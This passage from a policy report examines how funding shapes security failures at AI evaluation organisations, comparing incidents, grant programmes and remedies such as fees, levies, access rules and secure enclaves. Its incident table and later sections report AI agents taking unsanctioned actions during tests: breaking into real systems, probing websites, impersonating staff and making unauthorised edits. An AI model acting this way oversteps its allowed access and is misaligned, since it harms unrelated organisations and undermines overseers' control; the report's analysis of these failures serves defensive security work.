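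The number of recipients probably mattered more than how any one of them was funded. If Meta had sent the weights to 500 people, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 92 per cent. Giving every recipient a security engineer wouldn't have done much to stop someone who wanted to share the files.

The LLaMA leak is also a poor test of the funding explanation because whoever was responsible may well have had restricted funding. Many academic researchers depend on project grants, and nobody has publicly established who leaked the model.

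### The cases side by side

METR's stolen key is in the last row for comparison.

| Who paid | Organisation | Kind of failure | What was missing | Who noticed, and how soon | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Irregular | Containment | A sealed test environment and better monitoring | Probably Anthropic, about six months after the earliest case | Models broke into real systems and 15 systems ran malicious code |
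| Taxpayers | AISI | Containment | Limits on internet access and monitoring during the test | AISI's security team, within about three days | Limited effects, with no serious harm found |
| Probably developers | Trajectory Labs | Containment | – | – | Agents probed a website and impersonated staff, without reaching private data |
| Probably Anthropic | The contractor for Mythos Preview | Intrusion | Tighter limits on access | Apparently journalists, within three weeks | Unauthorised use, with no attacks reported |
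| Many sources | A recipient of LLaMA | Leak by someone with access | Control over copies | The public, in about a week | Permanent loss of control over the weights |
| Donors | METR | Intrusion | A working login and a limit on spending | METR's staff, after three weeks | About $600,000 of stolen model use |

Irregular and AISI had serious security failures without depending on restricted grants, so such grants are not necessary for a serious failure. Changing only the terms of philanthropic grants will leave most of the causes of the 2026 incidents in place.

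These cases can't show whether restricted grants make a breach more likely. Restrictions could raise the risk even though organisations funded in other ways also have breaches. To find out, one would need to know how many organisations of each kind had no incidents, and nobody has published such a count.

The table contains one donor-funded organisation with a failure (METR) and four with other funding, leaving out LLaMA. Here is what those numbers would imply under three invented totals:

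| Organisations that exist | Failure rate among the donor-funded | Failure rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 donor-funded, 20 others | 20% | 20% |
| 5 donor-funded, 80 others | 20% | 5% |
| 20 donor-funded, 8 others | 5% | 50% |

The same five failures could mean that donor funding makes no difference to the risk, quadruples it or cuts it by 90%. The answer would also depend on whether the comparison should include contractors like the one with access to Mythos Preview, since a developer may have hundreds of contractors and only a few evaluators.

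An accurate count might still mislead, because there are so few organisations. Suppose restrictions doubled the yearly chance of a failure from 20 to 40 per cent, and we observed ten organisations with restricted grants and ten without for a year. There would still be about a 22 per cent chance that the first group had no more failures than the second.

It is unclear what should count as one incident. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, linked three developers' incidents to a single evaluator, Irregular. Those developers and Google have now reported seven incidents there in total, but Irregular attributes the ones disclosed by August to a single underlying problem. Counting all seven separately would make fee-funded evaluators look far worse because of what may be one firm's error.

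### Uneven disclosure and exposure

Organisations also differ in how their failures become public. METR and AISI published their own accounts. Irregular waited until all the customers involved had commented, so an incident its customers preferred to keep quiet might never have become public. The contractor in the Mythos case has still not been publicly named. If fee-funded firms generally disclose less than charities and public bodies, the table understates the firms' share of failures.

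Some failures stay hidden because nobody looks for them. Willison (2026) collects reports of accidental attacks by AI agents. In one, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. In another, OpenAI's agents made unauthorised edits on Wikimedia's websites, which the Wikimedia Foundation found by investigating its own records. Not all of these cases involved an outside evaluator, but they make it unlikely that the six organisations in the table are the only ones to have had incidents.

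Organisations' exposure to incidents varies even more than their disclosure. Anthropic's review in July found three incidents in 141,006 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. These rates are a poor measure of how careful each organisation was, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas many of the runs in Anthropic's review may have had none. The choice of model also mattered. In AISI's tests, under the same funding and the same security team, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). Other models took none in 44 runs.

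METR's initial scan for hacking by agents during its evaluations found none. This is not evidence that donor funding leads to better containment than government funding, because METR and AISI run different tests. An evaluator that only asks models written questions could have very poor security and still never have a containment failure.

The funding explanation is most plausible for intrusions, but the comparison there is especially limited because it includes only METR and an unnamed contractor that may not have done any evaluations. Irregular's and AISI's incidents show that money from other sources doesn't guarantee a well-contained test, but they provide almost no evidence about whether funding from fees or taxes leads to better protection for passwords, laptops and servers.

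Developers are in the best position to make a fairer comparison. A company such as Anthropic knows which outside organisations have access to its models and can ask them about their funding, staff and incidents. It could then compare evaluators of similar size doing similar tests, including those that had no incidents.

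## Evaluations of flexible grants and grants for security

If donors' restrictions stop nonprofits from paying for security, nonprofits should buy more of it when a donor gives them money without conditions. Two large programmes of flexible giving allow a partial test. MacKenzie Scott has given more than $19bn to over 2,000 organisations and let them decide how and when to spend it. The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme (Building Institutions and Networks) gives social justice groups five-year grants that combine general support with money to strengthen the organisation. Ford committed $2bn to it over 12 years from 2016, according to Devex's *What Ford’s $2B trust-based initiative can teach fundraisers today*.

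### What Scott's recipients did with the money

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), which researches and advises donors, studied Scott's gifts for three years. Fortune (2022) reported that, in the first results, 98 per cent of the 277 nonprofits that responded were putting money into improving their programmes and starting new ones. The final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), uses answers from 813 recipients, 43 per cent of those approached. The median gift was $5m, compared with a median grant of $123,000 from the larger foundations in CEP's records. It equalled 77 per cent of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

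| Use of Scott's gift, made or planned | Share of recipients |
|---|---|
| Improving existing programmes | 62% |
| Starting new programmes | 61% |
| Building reserves | 56% |
| Upgrading technology | 47% |
| Training staff and leaders | 46% |
| Raising pay | 37% |
| Hiring outside consultants | 35% |

Technology was the most common use on CEP's list of operational spending, ahead of training and pay. That fits the idea that nonprofits had been putting off technology purchases because nobody would fund them. But the 47 per cent is a share of organisations, not of money, and it includes organisations that only planned an upgrade. CEP's list had no entry for security, and a technology upgrade could be a new donor database rather than a better login system. Some of these nonprofits would have upgraded without Scott's money, and CEP didn't survey similar nonprofits that got no gift.

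CEP did have a comparison group for finances. It matched recipients with nonprofits of similar budget, field and sources of income, and compared their tax returns. Two years after the gift, recipients' spending had grown by nearly 50 per cent at the median, compared with about 25 per cent for the other nonprofits. Recipients also had twice as many months of spending in reserve.

In Walsh's study of the same gifts, overhead grew roughly in step with total spending, so faster growth could have left recipients with more money for security. But CEP's comparison is looser than Walsh's. It counted years from the date of the gift for recipients but used 2020 to 2023 for all other nonprofits. Only 512 recipients had tax returns for the second year after their gift, about half the number in the earlier years. The well-run organisations that Scott chose might also have grown faster without the gifts.

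About two thirds of recipients used some of the money to hire, adding a median of two people. Of the 477 that answered a question about those posts, 97 per cent had kept them or added more. This suggests that nonprofits can turn a one-off gift into lasting jobs. That is encouraging for security, because someone has to watch a monitoring system for as long as it runs. It may be too early to tell whether the jobs will last, though, because even the organisations that received gifts in 2020 had spent a median of only 60 per cent of them. The figures also don't separate security staff from other hires.

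About half of Scott's recipients spent the largest part of their gift on programmes, which for an evaluator means research. If evaluators behave similarly, most will spend some of their unrestricted money on technology and people, and a lot of it on more research.

### BUILD's second budget line

BUILD is a closer match for a security grant because Ford restricts some of the money. According to Devex, the budget has one line for general support and one for institutional strengthening. Grantees decide what counts as strengthening, but they have to spend a significant part of the grant on it. Three quarters of the grants were between $1m and $4m, or $200,000 to $800,000 a year.

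Ford hired the consultancy NIRAS to evaluate the programme. For the interim report, *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (2020), NIRAS surveyed 136 grantees and interviewed 56. One grantee admitted that it probably wouldn't have spent much on strengthening itself "if we weren't forced to". The final report, also titled *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 2022), describes a similar reaction at the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which already had some general support from other funders. The center said that BUILD's separate money made strengthening a clear priority and avoided the feeling of "taking away funding from highly valued program goals".

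This is the best evidence in either programme that earmarked money can protect security better than unrestricted money. If an evaluator's director hires a security engineer with general funds, less money is left for research, and colleagues will notice. A separate budget line for security avoids this trade-off. The evidence is a few people's accounts of their own motives, but they had no obvious reason to argue for less freedom over their funding.

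Some grantees, however, moved the money into programmes only. Bisiaux and colleagues give them as examples of the very few organisations that BUILD didn't suit. A later evaluation, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), describes an organisation that moved to another kind of Ford grant, with slightly less money and none set aside for the institution. The organisation then found it harder to pay for institutional priorities.

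NIRAS credits BUILD grants with enabling some grantees to invest in physical and digital security. In its example of organisations working in dangerous places, general support paid for staff to stay in safer accommodation, and the strengthening money paid for protocols that required them to do so. An AI evaluation organisation might likewise buy secure laptops with general support and use money set aside for security to pay the person who ensures that researchers keep their keys on them.

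In these evaluations, "security" covers responses to lawsuits and psychological stress as well as hackers. No published figures appear to show how much BUILD money was spent on computer security or whether grantees suffered fewer breaches. Better systems aren't always safer. Two long-established grantees used BUILD to replace paper administration with digital systems, an overdue change that also made them more exposed to hackers.

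Grantees that received more than 30 per cent of their budget from BUILD concentrated on strategy, financial management, communications and reserves, while those that received less than 15 per cent concentrated on information technology, internal communications and data analysis. NIRAS attributes the difference to the first group still having to get the fundamentals in place. A young evaluator might reasonably spend its first flexible grant on an accountant for the same reason.

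### BUILD's effects on finances and staff

In the interviews for the 2020 report, 21 of the 56 grantees said they had used the money for things like more staff, better pay and more secure jobs. By 2024, 85 per cent of grantees in the survey by Dwyer-Voss and colleagues considered themselves more financially resilient than before BUILD. The evaluators used 110 responses from a possible 289. Of the 22 organisations for which they had adequate financial data, 17 had increased their unrestricted reserves, and the median organisation could survive 3.7 months longer without new income than before the grant.

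The same survey asked whether BUILD had contributed to any of four financial problems.

| Problem | Share of grantees in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about future BUILD money disrupted planning | 38% |
| Growth paid for by BUILD could not continue after the grant | 30% |
| The organisation became more dependent on Ford | 19% |
| Other funders pulled back | 13% |

In 2021, only 16 per cent reported unsustainable growth. The increase makes sense because more of the grants were ending, but it is a warning for anyone who plans to hire a security engineer on a five-year grant. Bisiaux and colleagues found that some grantees began to cut their BUILD investments in the third year because they expected the money to stop. An engineer hired in the first year could be looking for another job by the end of the third.

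### Relying on recipients' word

Nearly all the favourable evidence on both programmes comes from grantees. A director who has just received $5m is likely to speak well of the donor, and a BUILD grantee may be hoping for a second grant. CEP itself received $10m from Scott, although it paid for this study with other donors' money and left itself out of the sample. Bisiaux and colleagues acknowledge that they relied partly on grantees' own reports and did not validate each grantee's results externally. Still, BUILD's 2024 respondents weren't simply flattering Ford, since 85 per cent of them reported at least one of the problems above.

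Self-reports are especially weak evidence about security, because a director can't report a breach that nobody has noticed. A funder could get a better measure by paying outside specialists to try to break into its grantees' systems before and after a grant. If it chose at random which grantees got the money this year and which got it next year, it could also separate the grant's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. The tests would cost little compared with a programme like BUILD, and would give grantees a list of weaknesses to fix.

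### Money meant for security

When AI safety funders pay for security, they largely pay for research on it. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a post by Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, lists problems that need more attention, such as preventing the theft of model weights and detecting AI systems that run without permission. Chaver roughly estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on these problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. The post isn't an official Coefficient Giving position.

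The post directs readers to two of Coefficient Giving's funding programmes, one for people changing careers and one for AI governance projects. Neither seems designed to help an existing evaluator secure its laptops. Research on protecting model weights may eventually produce tools that evaluators can use, but it won't fix a broken login on a researcher's server.

It could even make hiring harder. Chaver thinks the research is short of mid-career security engineers with experience at AI companies, large cloud providers or national security agencies. An evaluator looking for a security chief would want to hire the same people, though someone with more ordinary experience could handle its everyday protection.

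In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim argued that groups researching AI strategy were becoming targets too and should invest in security early, because it is hard to add later. They recommended starting with cheap measures, such as up-to-date devices, end-to-end encryption and strong multi-factor authentication, and invited organisations to ask them for help. On this view, the best time to give a nonprofit a security grant is when it starts up, although it is also least likely then to have staff who know how to spend the money.

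Other funders have tried to supply the missing knowledge. The Ford Foundation offers a free Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, a questionnaire that helps nonprofits find gaps in their security. It should help a director who lacks skill more than one who lacks money, since a nonprofit that learns it needs an engineer must still find the money to hire one. The Common Good Cyber Fund supports nonprofits that provide security services to others, which is closer to paying for a shared security team. Counting completed questionnaires or grants wouldn't show whether either programme had prevented a breach.

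### Four grant designs

A funder that wants an evaluator to be secure can change its grants in at least four ways. Each blocks a specific step by which restricted grants lead to security failures.

| Design | Link it breaks | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| General operating support | Donors restrict their grants | The recipient spends the money on research |
| Full indirect cost rate | Restriction lowers overhead spending | The funder bases the rate on past costs, which include no engineer |
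| Named security line | Low overhead spending weakens security | The recipient withdraws money it was already spending on security |
| Shared security team | Low overhead spending weakens security | An intruder who compromises the team can reach every member |

None of the grant designs directly affects whether weak security leads to actual failures. Under any of them, METR's researcher might still have put a key on a personal server. An engineer with time to review the server could have noticed the broken login, but only if the researcher had mentioned the server.

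Suppose the three funders of the invented nonprofit convert their grants of $990,000 each to general operating support and add no money. The director could then hire the $200,000 engineer, but would have to pay the salary from the same $2.97m. The nonprofit's 12 researchers cost about $160,000 each, so the engineer would cost as much as one and a quarter researchers. Many directors would keep the researchers. General support improves security most when it comes with extra money or goes to an organisation that already wants better security.

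Flexible funding may also be hard to get. CEP surveyed 243 foundation leaders, and only 7 per cent said that Scott's approach had influenced their own grantmaking to any real extent. Most of the leaders thought their foundation should give more large, unrestricted, multiyear grants.

Under a full indirect cost rate, the funder keeps its restrictions but pays each project's full share of the organisation's running costs. The funder would probably calculate that share from the nonprofit's latest accounts. In the invented case, the accounts show $270,000 of shared costs and $2.7m of direct costs, so the full rate is 10 per cent, which the nonprofit already receives. The calculation leaves out the cost of an engineer because the nonprofit has never had one.

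The funder can avoid this problem by basing the rate on next year's budget, which would raise it to about 17.4 per cent. Funders can make such changes quickly. Bisiaux and colleagues report that during the pandemic some funders let grantees raise the overhead share of a project from 15 to 30 per cent. But a higher rate can pay for any overhead, so the director could still spend the extra money on things other than security.

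**Named security line.** The funder can write the engineer into the grant and refuse to pay for anything else from that line. Whether this does more for security than unrestricted money depends on what the recipient would have done anyway. The evaluator in the earlier worked case shows the difference if it receives another $200,000 a year:

| Evaluator | Security spending before | After $200,000 of unrestricted money | After $200,000 for security only |
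|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own loss and can move money freely | $73,000 | $73,000 | $200,000 |
| Counts a tenth of the external loss and can move money freely | $324,000 | $324,000 | $324,000 |
| Counts a tenth of the external loss, but its other grants limit security spending to $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The evaluator in the top row already spends what it considers the right amount on security, so it puts all the unrestricted money into research. The security grant forces it to spend more on security, and its chance of a breach falls from 17.3 to 10 per cent. It also stops spending its own $73,000, so the funder pays $200,000 to raise security spending by $127,000.

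In the middle row, the security grant does not increase security spending because the evaluator uses it to replace its own money. The funder could require the evaluator to maintain its existing security spending, which would raise the total to $524,000. In the bottom row, the funding explanation is correct and both kinds of grant work equally well. A security grant therefore has an advantage over a flexible one mainly when the recipient undervalues security, which is not the problem that the funding explanation describes.

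Funders also have to define the security budget line carefully. NIRAS found that BUILD grantees varied in how much they spent on institutional strengthening and in what they thought it included. An evaluator could similarly describe a researcher's new laptop as security. But if the definition is so narrow that it covers only software, grantees can't use the money to pay someone to read the alerts.

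**Shared security team.** Several funders could pay for one team to protect many nonprofits. Its biggest advantage is continuous monitoring. A single engineer working 40 hours a week is absent for about three quarters of the time. Covering every hour takes at least five people once holidays are included, or about $1m a year at $200,000 each. Ten small evaluators could share that team for $100,000 each per year, though none would hire five security engineers alone. A commercial monitoring firm also spreads its costs across clients, but its staff would know less about testing AI models.

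Because the team needs access to all ten organisations, an intruder who compromises it could reach every one of them. Suppose that each evaluator alone has a 10 per cent chance of a breach in a year and that the team halves it. Suppose also that an intruder has a 2 per cent chance of compromising the team and, through it, every member. Each evaluator's total risk falls to about 6.9 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten has a breach falls from 65 to 41 per cent. But there is now a 2 per cent chance that all ten are breached at once, which would almost never happen if they were independent.

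Developers would have to agree to let the team access their confidential information, and they might refuse if the team also worked for an evaluator they distrusted. The team would also need authority, because a busy director may ignore it if it can only advise. But if it can shut down a server in the middle of a test, researchers may try to hide their servers from it.

The team could also be difficult to fund, because each funder would benefit from waiting for another to contribute, as foundations seem to do with overhead. If one large funder paid for the whole team and then changed its priorities, all ten evaluators would lose their security staff at the same time.

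## Fees, public provision, access rules and work on the developer's premises

Donors can change only the terms of their own gifts, but developers and governments can pay evaluators themselves, refuse access to those with poor security, or keep secrets on their own machines so that a breach at an evaluator exposes less.

Some of these remedies ease the limits on the evaluator's budget, and others make someone who could have prevented a breach bear the resulting losses. The scores below are judgements, because no published study appears to have measured how any of these remedies affects evaluators' security.

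| Remedy | Does it relax a budget limit? | Does it make someone bear the external loss? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | Yes | Partly, if the contract demands good security | The evaluator depends on the company it judges |
| Levy or pooled fund | Yes | Only if the fund sets security conditions | Somebody has to choose the evaluators fairly |
| Government institute | Yes, for the institute | Partly, through political blame | Its budget and access depend on politics |
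| State-run secure facility | Yes, since the evaluator needs less security of its own | Partly, since the state becomes the guard | The government decides who may enter |
| Security conditions on access | No, they add costs | Yes, since an evaluator with poor security loses work | They can shut out small organisations |
| Liability for leaks | No | Yes, up to the value of the evaluator's assets | Evaluators may refuse the riskiest work |
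| Compulsory insurance | No, it adds a premium | Yes, if the premium reflects the risk | Insurers know little about the risk |
| Work on the developer's systems | Partly | Yes, for the developer's own secrets | The developer can watch the evaluator |

### Developer fees

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for outside auditors to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would see far more than most evaluators do now, including incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of decisions, so they would have more to protect. The paper's co-authors include staff of AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, which could all gain from greater demand for audits.

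A fee is the simplest way to pay for that protection. METR offered its security chief and security engineer a combined $730,000 to $1.16m a year. An evaluator that did 12 assessments a year could recover this by adding $61,000 to $97,000 to the price of each. But the security team would cost the same in a year with only six assessments, so an annual retainer would work better than a fee per assessment.

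A developer that pays a fee can also demand security in return and check that it gets it. In the earlier worked case, where a breach would cost the evaluator $1m and everyone else $50m, suppose that $20m of the $50m would fall on the developer. If the two chose the level of security that was best for them jointly, they would spend about $694,000 a year. The evaluator alone would spend $73,000, and the best level for society is $1.14m. The joint level is still below the best level for society because neither party bears the harm to the public. Irregular's customers were paying it for tests when models broke into the websites of unrelated organisations.

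An evaluator that takes fees from the developers it evaluates loses some independence. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on an audit's results, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. An evaluator that earns $500,000 twice a year from one developer stands to lose $5m over five years if it offends that developer. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for clients' business began "rubber stamping".

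As a safeguard, some other fields limit how much an auditor can earn from any one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. This would be hard to copy in frontier AI because there are very few developers. An evaluator whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 16.7 per cent of its fees from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15 per cent and 11 to get below 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

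An evaluator's findings are easier to believe when it refuses fees. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size and questions of a survey on how people used the company's models. An evaluator paid by Anthropic might have written the same review, but readers would have had more reason to suspect that it had left something out.

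METR still depended on Anthropic for evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could be less helpful next time. A developer can therefore still put pressure on an evaluator that takes no fee by limiting its access to evidence, though not by withholding payment.

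### Levies and pooled funds

A pooled fund could collect developers' money without letting each developer choose who evaluates it. Brundage and colleagues mention industry-wide levies, pools run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI. They don't recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. They do want to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

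Tech Policy Press published a more specific proposal, an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first instalment. The article describes philanthropic support for assessments as "unpredictable and insufficient". This criticism concerns the amount and reliability of donors' money, not restrictions on it.

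Security would be a small part of such a fund. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full time. If there are 300, and each group of 20 needs one security specialist at $450,000 a year, the specialists would cost $6.75m a year. Split between six companies, that is about $1.1m each, a tiny sum for a company like Google.

The hard part is deciding who chooses the evaluator. If developers still choose, an evaluator known for harsh findings will get less work, just as it would under ordinary fees. If the fund chooses but developers may refuse access, a developer can turn down evaluators until it gets one it likes. The fund therefore needs the power to assign an evaluator, and a developer that objects should have to give its reasons to somebody independent. A fund run by the developers' own industry body would struggle to convince outsiders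 that it was using this power fairly.

When a fund is voluntary, companies also have an incentive to let their competitors pay for it. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it needs a law or a regulator.

Pooling would not automatically solve the overhead problem either. If a fund paid for each assessment and added 10 per cent for shared costs, the hypothetical nonprofit described earlier still could not hire its engineer. METR would also have to decide whether passing through a pool makes a developer's money acceptable.

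### Government institutes and secure facilities

Public money can support evaluators much larger than the charities. AISI has annual funding of £66m and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, while METR spent $8.2m in 2024. Its bigger budget didn't prevent AISI's containment failure in July, but it probably helped AISI notice within days.

Government institutes are also becoming more attractive to thieves. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI, the US institute, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had arrangements with CAISI, so a single intrusion there could expose several developers.

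The institutes don't need to please donors or paying customers, but they depend on politicians. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI lacked permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. A security engineer there might have reason to worry about the next budget, much like an engineer on a short grant.

Politics can also make developers wary of working with the government. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its agreement with CAISI, but another company in a dispute with one part of the government might hesitate to show its plans to another. The rules aren't always public either. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting in August produced a voluntary framework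 for frontier AI, which the government did not publish.

A state-run facility could give charities a secure place to test models, whereas a government institute does nothing directly for the security of their laptops. The government would provide guarded rooms and servers, the developer would make its model available there, and evaluators would bring their tests. A charity with five staff could then use protection it could never afford alone, even if its donors were unwilling to pay for overhead. Regulators already run test environments for food, medical devices and car emissions.

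The charity would have to give up some control in exchange. Officials could refuse it entry or look at its tests, and export controls might keep out its foreign staff. It would still need to protect any notes and results it took away.

### Security conditions on access

Developers can refuse to work with an evaluator whose security is poor. The question is whether each developer should set its own conditions or all of them should share a standard.

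The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to arrange independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that complies with the code is presumed to meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

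The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator could help those that want to avoid outside scrutiny. If evaluators need good security to qualify, a strict standard will leave fewer to choose from, so a developer could search, find nobody qualified and go without an evaluation. Better funding for evaluators' security would prevent this by helping more of them qualify.

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. METR, SecureBio, AVERI, RAND and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues describe its first standard, AEF-1, and the provisions they mention are mainly about independence and openness. For example, an evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, and its pay can't depend on what it finds. Such rules help readers trust an evaluation, but they wouldn't prevent theft.

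Hurel and colleagues concentrate on security. They match each of their seven risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. They want people to have only the access their work requires, for a limited time, with protections proportionate to the danger. Checking an evaluator's security before granting access would be a natural way to apply these principles.

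Dividing the responsibility is sensible because an evaluator can't always fix a weakness by itself. For example, only the developer could have made it possible to put a spending limit on METR's stolen key.

A security check adds costs without providing money to cover them. Suppose an evaluator has to spend $300,000 on an audit, software and staff time to pass. That would be less than 4 per cent of METR's spending in 2024, but 30 per cent of the budget of an organisation that spends $1m a year. If the smaller organisation relies on restricted grants with low overhead rates, it may be unable to pay. Conditions on access would then make the funding explanation more important than it is now, because donors' restrictions would determine which organisations could do the work.

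Excluding some organisations may be right, because an evaluator that can't protect an unreleased model shouldn't have one, however good its research is. But some of the people with rare expertise, in virology for instance, probably work in very small groups, and developers would lose their help.

There are cheaper ways to include small groups. A group that only scores a model's written answers doesn't need the same protections as one that can alter the model. Brundage and colleagues also expect lead auditors to bring in specialists as subcontractors. A five-person group could work on the lead auditor's systems and rely on its security, though the lead auditor would then have more people to monitor.

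A shared standard would also save money. If six developers each sent an evaluator their own questionnaire, and each took 100 hours to complete, the evaluator would spend 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. A single check accepted by all six would take 100 hours. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, has published guidance on best practice for evaluations. A common check could build on work like this.

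A developer that checks evaluators' security itself could use security as a pretext for rejecting an evaluator that had criticised it. An independent accreditor would make this harder. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, along with an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Accreditation would also give evaluators a stronger reason to prevent careless leaks, because an evaluator that lost its accreditation over one could lose all its clients at once instead of a single client.

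The checker would have to look beyond paperwork. METR's audit did not cover the personal server from which an attacker took its key. Specialists paid to break in might have found that server, and would at least have had a reason to look for it.

### Liability and insurance

Contracts can make an evaluator pay for a leak, and Brundage and colleagues recommend this along with professional penalties for auditors who mishandle sensitive information. But an evaluator can't pay more than it owns, and auditors are usually much poorer than developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore also worry that auditors will turn down work on the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most useful.

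Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who test in good faith and follow good practice. Protecting auditors from being sued over honest but damaging reports would give them no reason to be careless with files. If the protection also covered negligent leaks, though, it would remove one of the few ways to make evaluators bear the losses they cause. The proposal would exclude auditors who misuse sensitive information, but losing information through carelessness isn't quite the same as misusing it.

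Compulsory insurance could cover losses larger than an evaluator's assets. Suppose an evaluator must buy $10m of cover and has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, and every breach leads to a full payout. The insurer would expect to pay out $500,000 a year and would charge more than that. If better security cut the chance to 2 per cent, the expected payout would fall to $200,000, so the evaluator could save around $300,000 a year in premiums.

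An insurer can charge a safer evaluator less only if it can tell which evaluators are safer, which is difficult when so few have ever reported a breach. Some insurers have instead started to exclude AI-related harms from their policies. Even the lower premium would be hard for a small charity to afford.

### Leaving the secrets with the developer

An evaluator can't leak files it never takes away. Developers can lend evaluators monitored laptops or have them work in the developers' offices. They can also set up a "clean room", as companies do in mergers, where a few approved people read sensitive documents in a closed physical or digital space. The US already places inspectors inside nuclear power plants and the largest banks.

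Some of METR's recent work would suit this arrangement, because it addressed questions that nobody could answer just by prompting a model. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and has assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October.

The developer would then be guarding its own secrets, so the organisation responsible for security would also be the one that suffered from a leak. It would usually have more money for the job as well. But this wouldn't have prevented all of the failures described earlier:

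| Failure | Would work on the developer's systems have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Unpublished results from sensitive models got into METR's public-facing database | Probably, if the results had never left the developer |
| An attacker took METR's key from a researcher's own server | Probably not, since the key was for public models |
| Irregular left an internet connection open during tests | Only if the developer had checked the connection itself |
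| A contractor's access let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview | No, since the access was already permitted |

The main new danger arises in the last case. An evaluator with the same access as an employee is one more insider, and a thief who stole that evaluator's login might see much more than the transcripts of one test. Evaluators also remember what they learn, so if the same people work inside several competing developers, each developer has reason to fear that its plans will reach the others.

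On-site work saves an evaluator money on servers but takes a lot of staff time. METR had 25 technical staff in November. If it placed two of them at each of six developers, nearly half would be away.

The evaluator also gives up some privacy, and a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the work, and a promise from developers not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. These protections are hard to combine with a monitored laptop, because software that would catch an evaluator stealing files could also record the tests. A third party could hold the monitoring records and release them only if theft is suspected, though it would need good security too.

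Control over publication is a separate problem. The four developers whose internal models METR tested early this year could decide which non-public evidence appeared in its public report, though METR says they had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) credits the four companies with allowing more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. A company that can withhold evidence from the public report can't change METR's conclusion, but it can prevent readers from checking the reasons for it. To address this in its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence.

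A secure enclave could protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that hides its contents from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The two sides first agree on a program and verify that the enclave is running it. The developer then loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions, both encrypted. The program runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed to share.

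Anthropic and AISI have tried this using OpenMined's software and Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues say that the method must become much more efficient before it can handle frontier models. It also requires both sides to check the program properly, and the evaluator still has to protect the results. An enclave does not help evaluators interview staff or judge whether a company's managers take warnings seriously.

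A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less. This mathematical technique lets a developer prove a particular statement about its system without disclosing anything else, so no outsider would have to hold the developer's secrets. Current versions need too much computing power to be used at this scale.

### The six companies' auditors

Demand for outside auditors is about to rise. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to have controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee it all.

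On 3 December, the companies agreed with the government on deadlines of 31 December for hiring their auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their internal controls in place. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

None of the published commitments places a security duty on the auditors. Under the accord, companies should make sure that their models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways, but that concerns the companies' own controls. An auditor that assesses those controls will learn which ones don't work, and a list of the gaps in a developer's monitoring would be very useful to an intruder.

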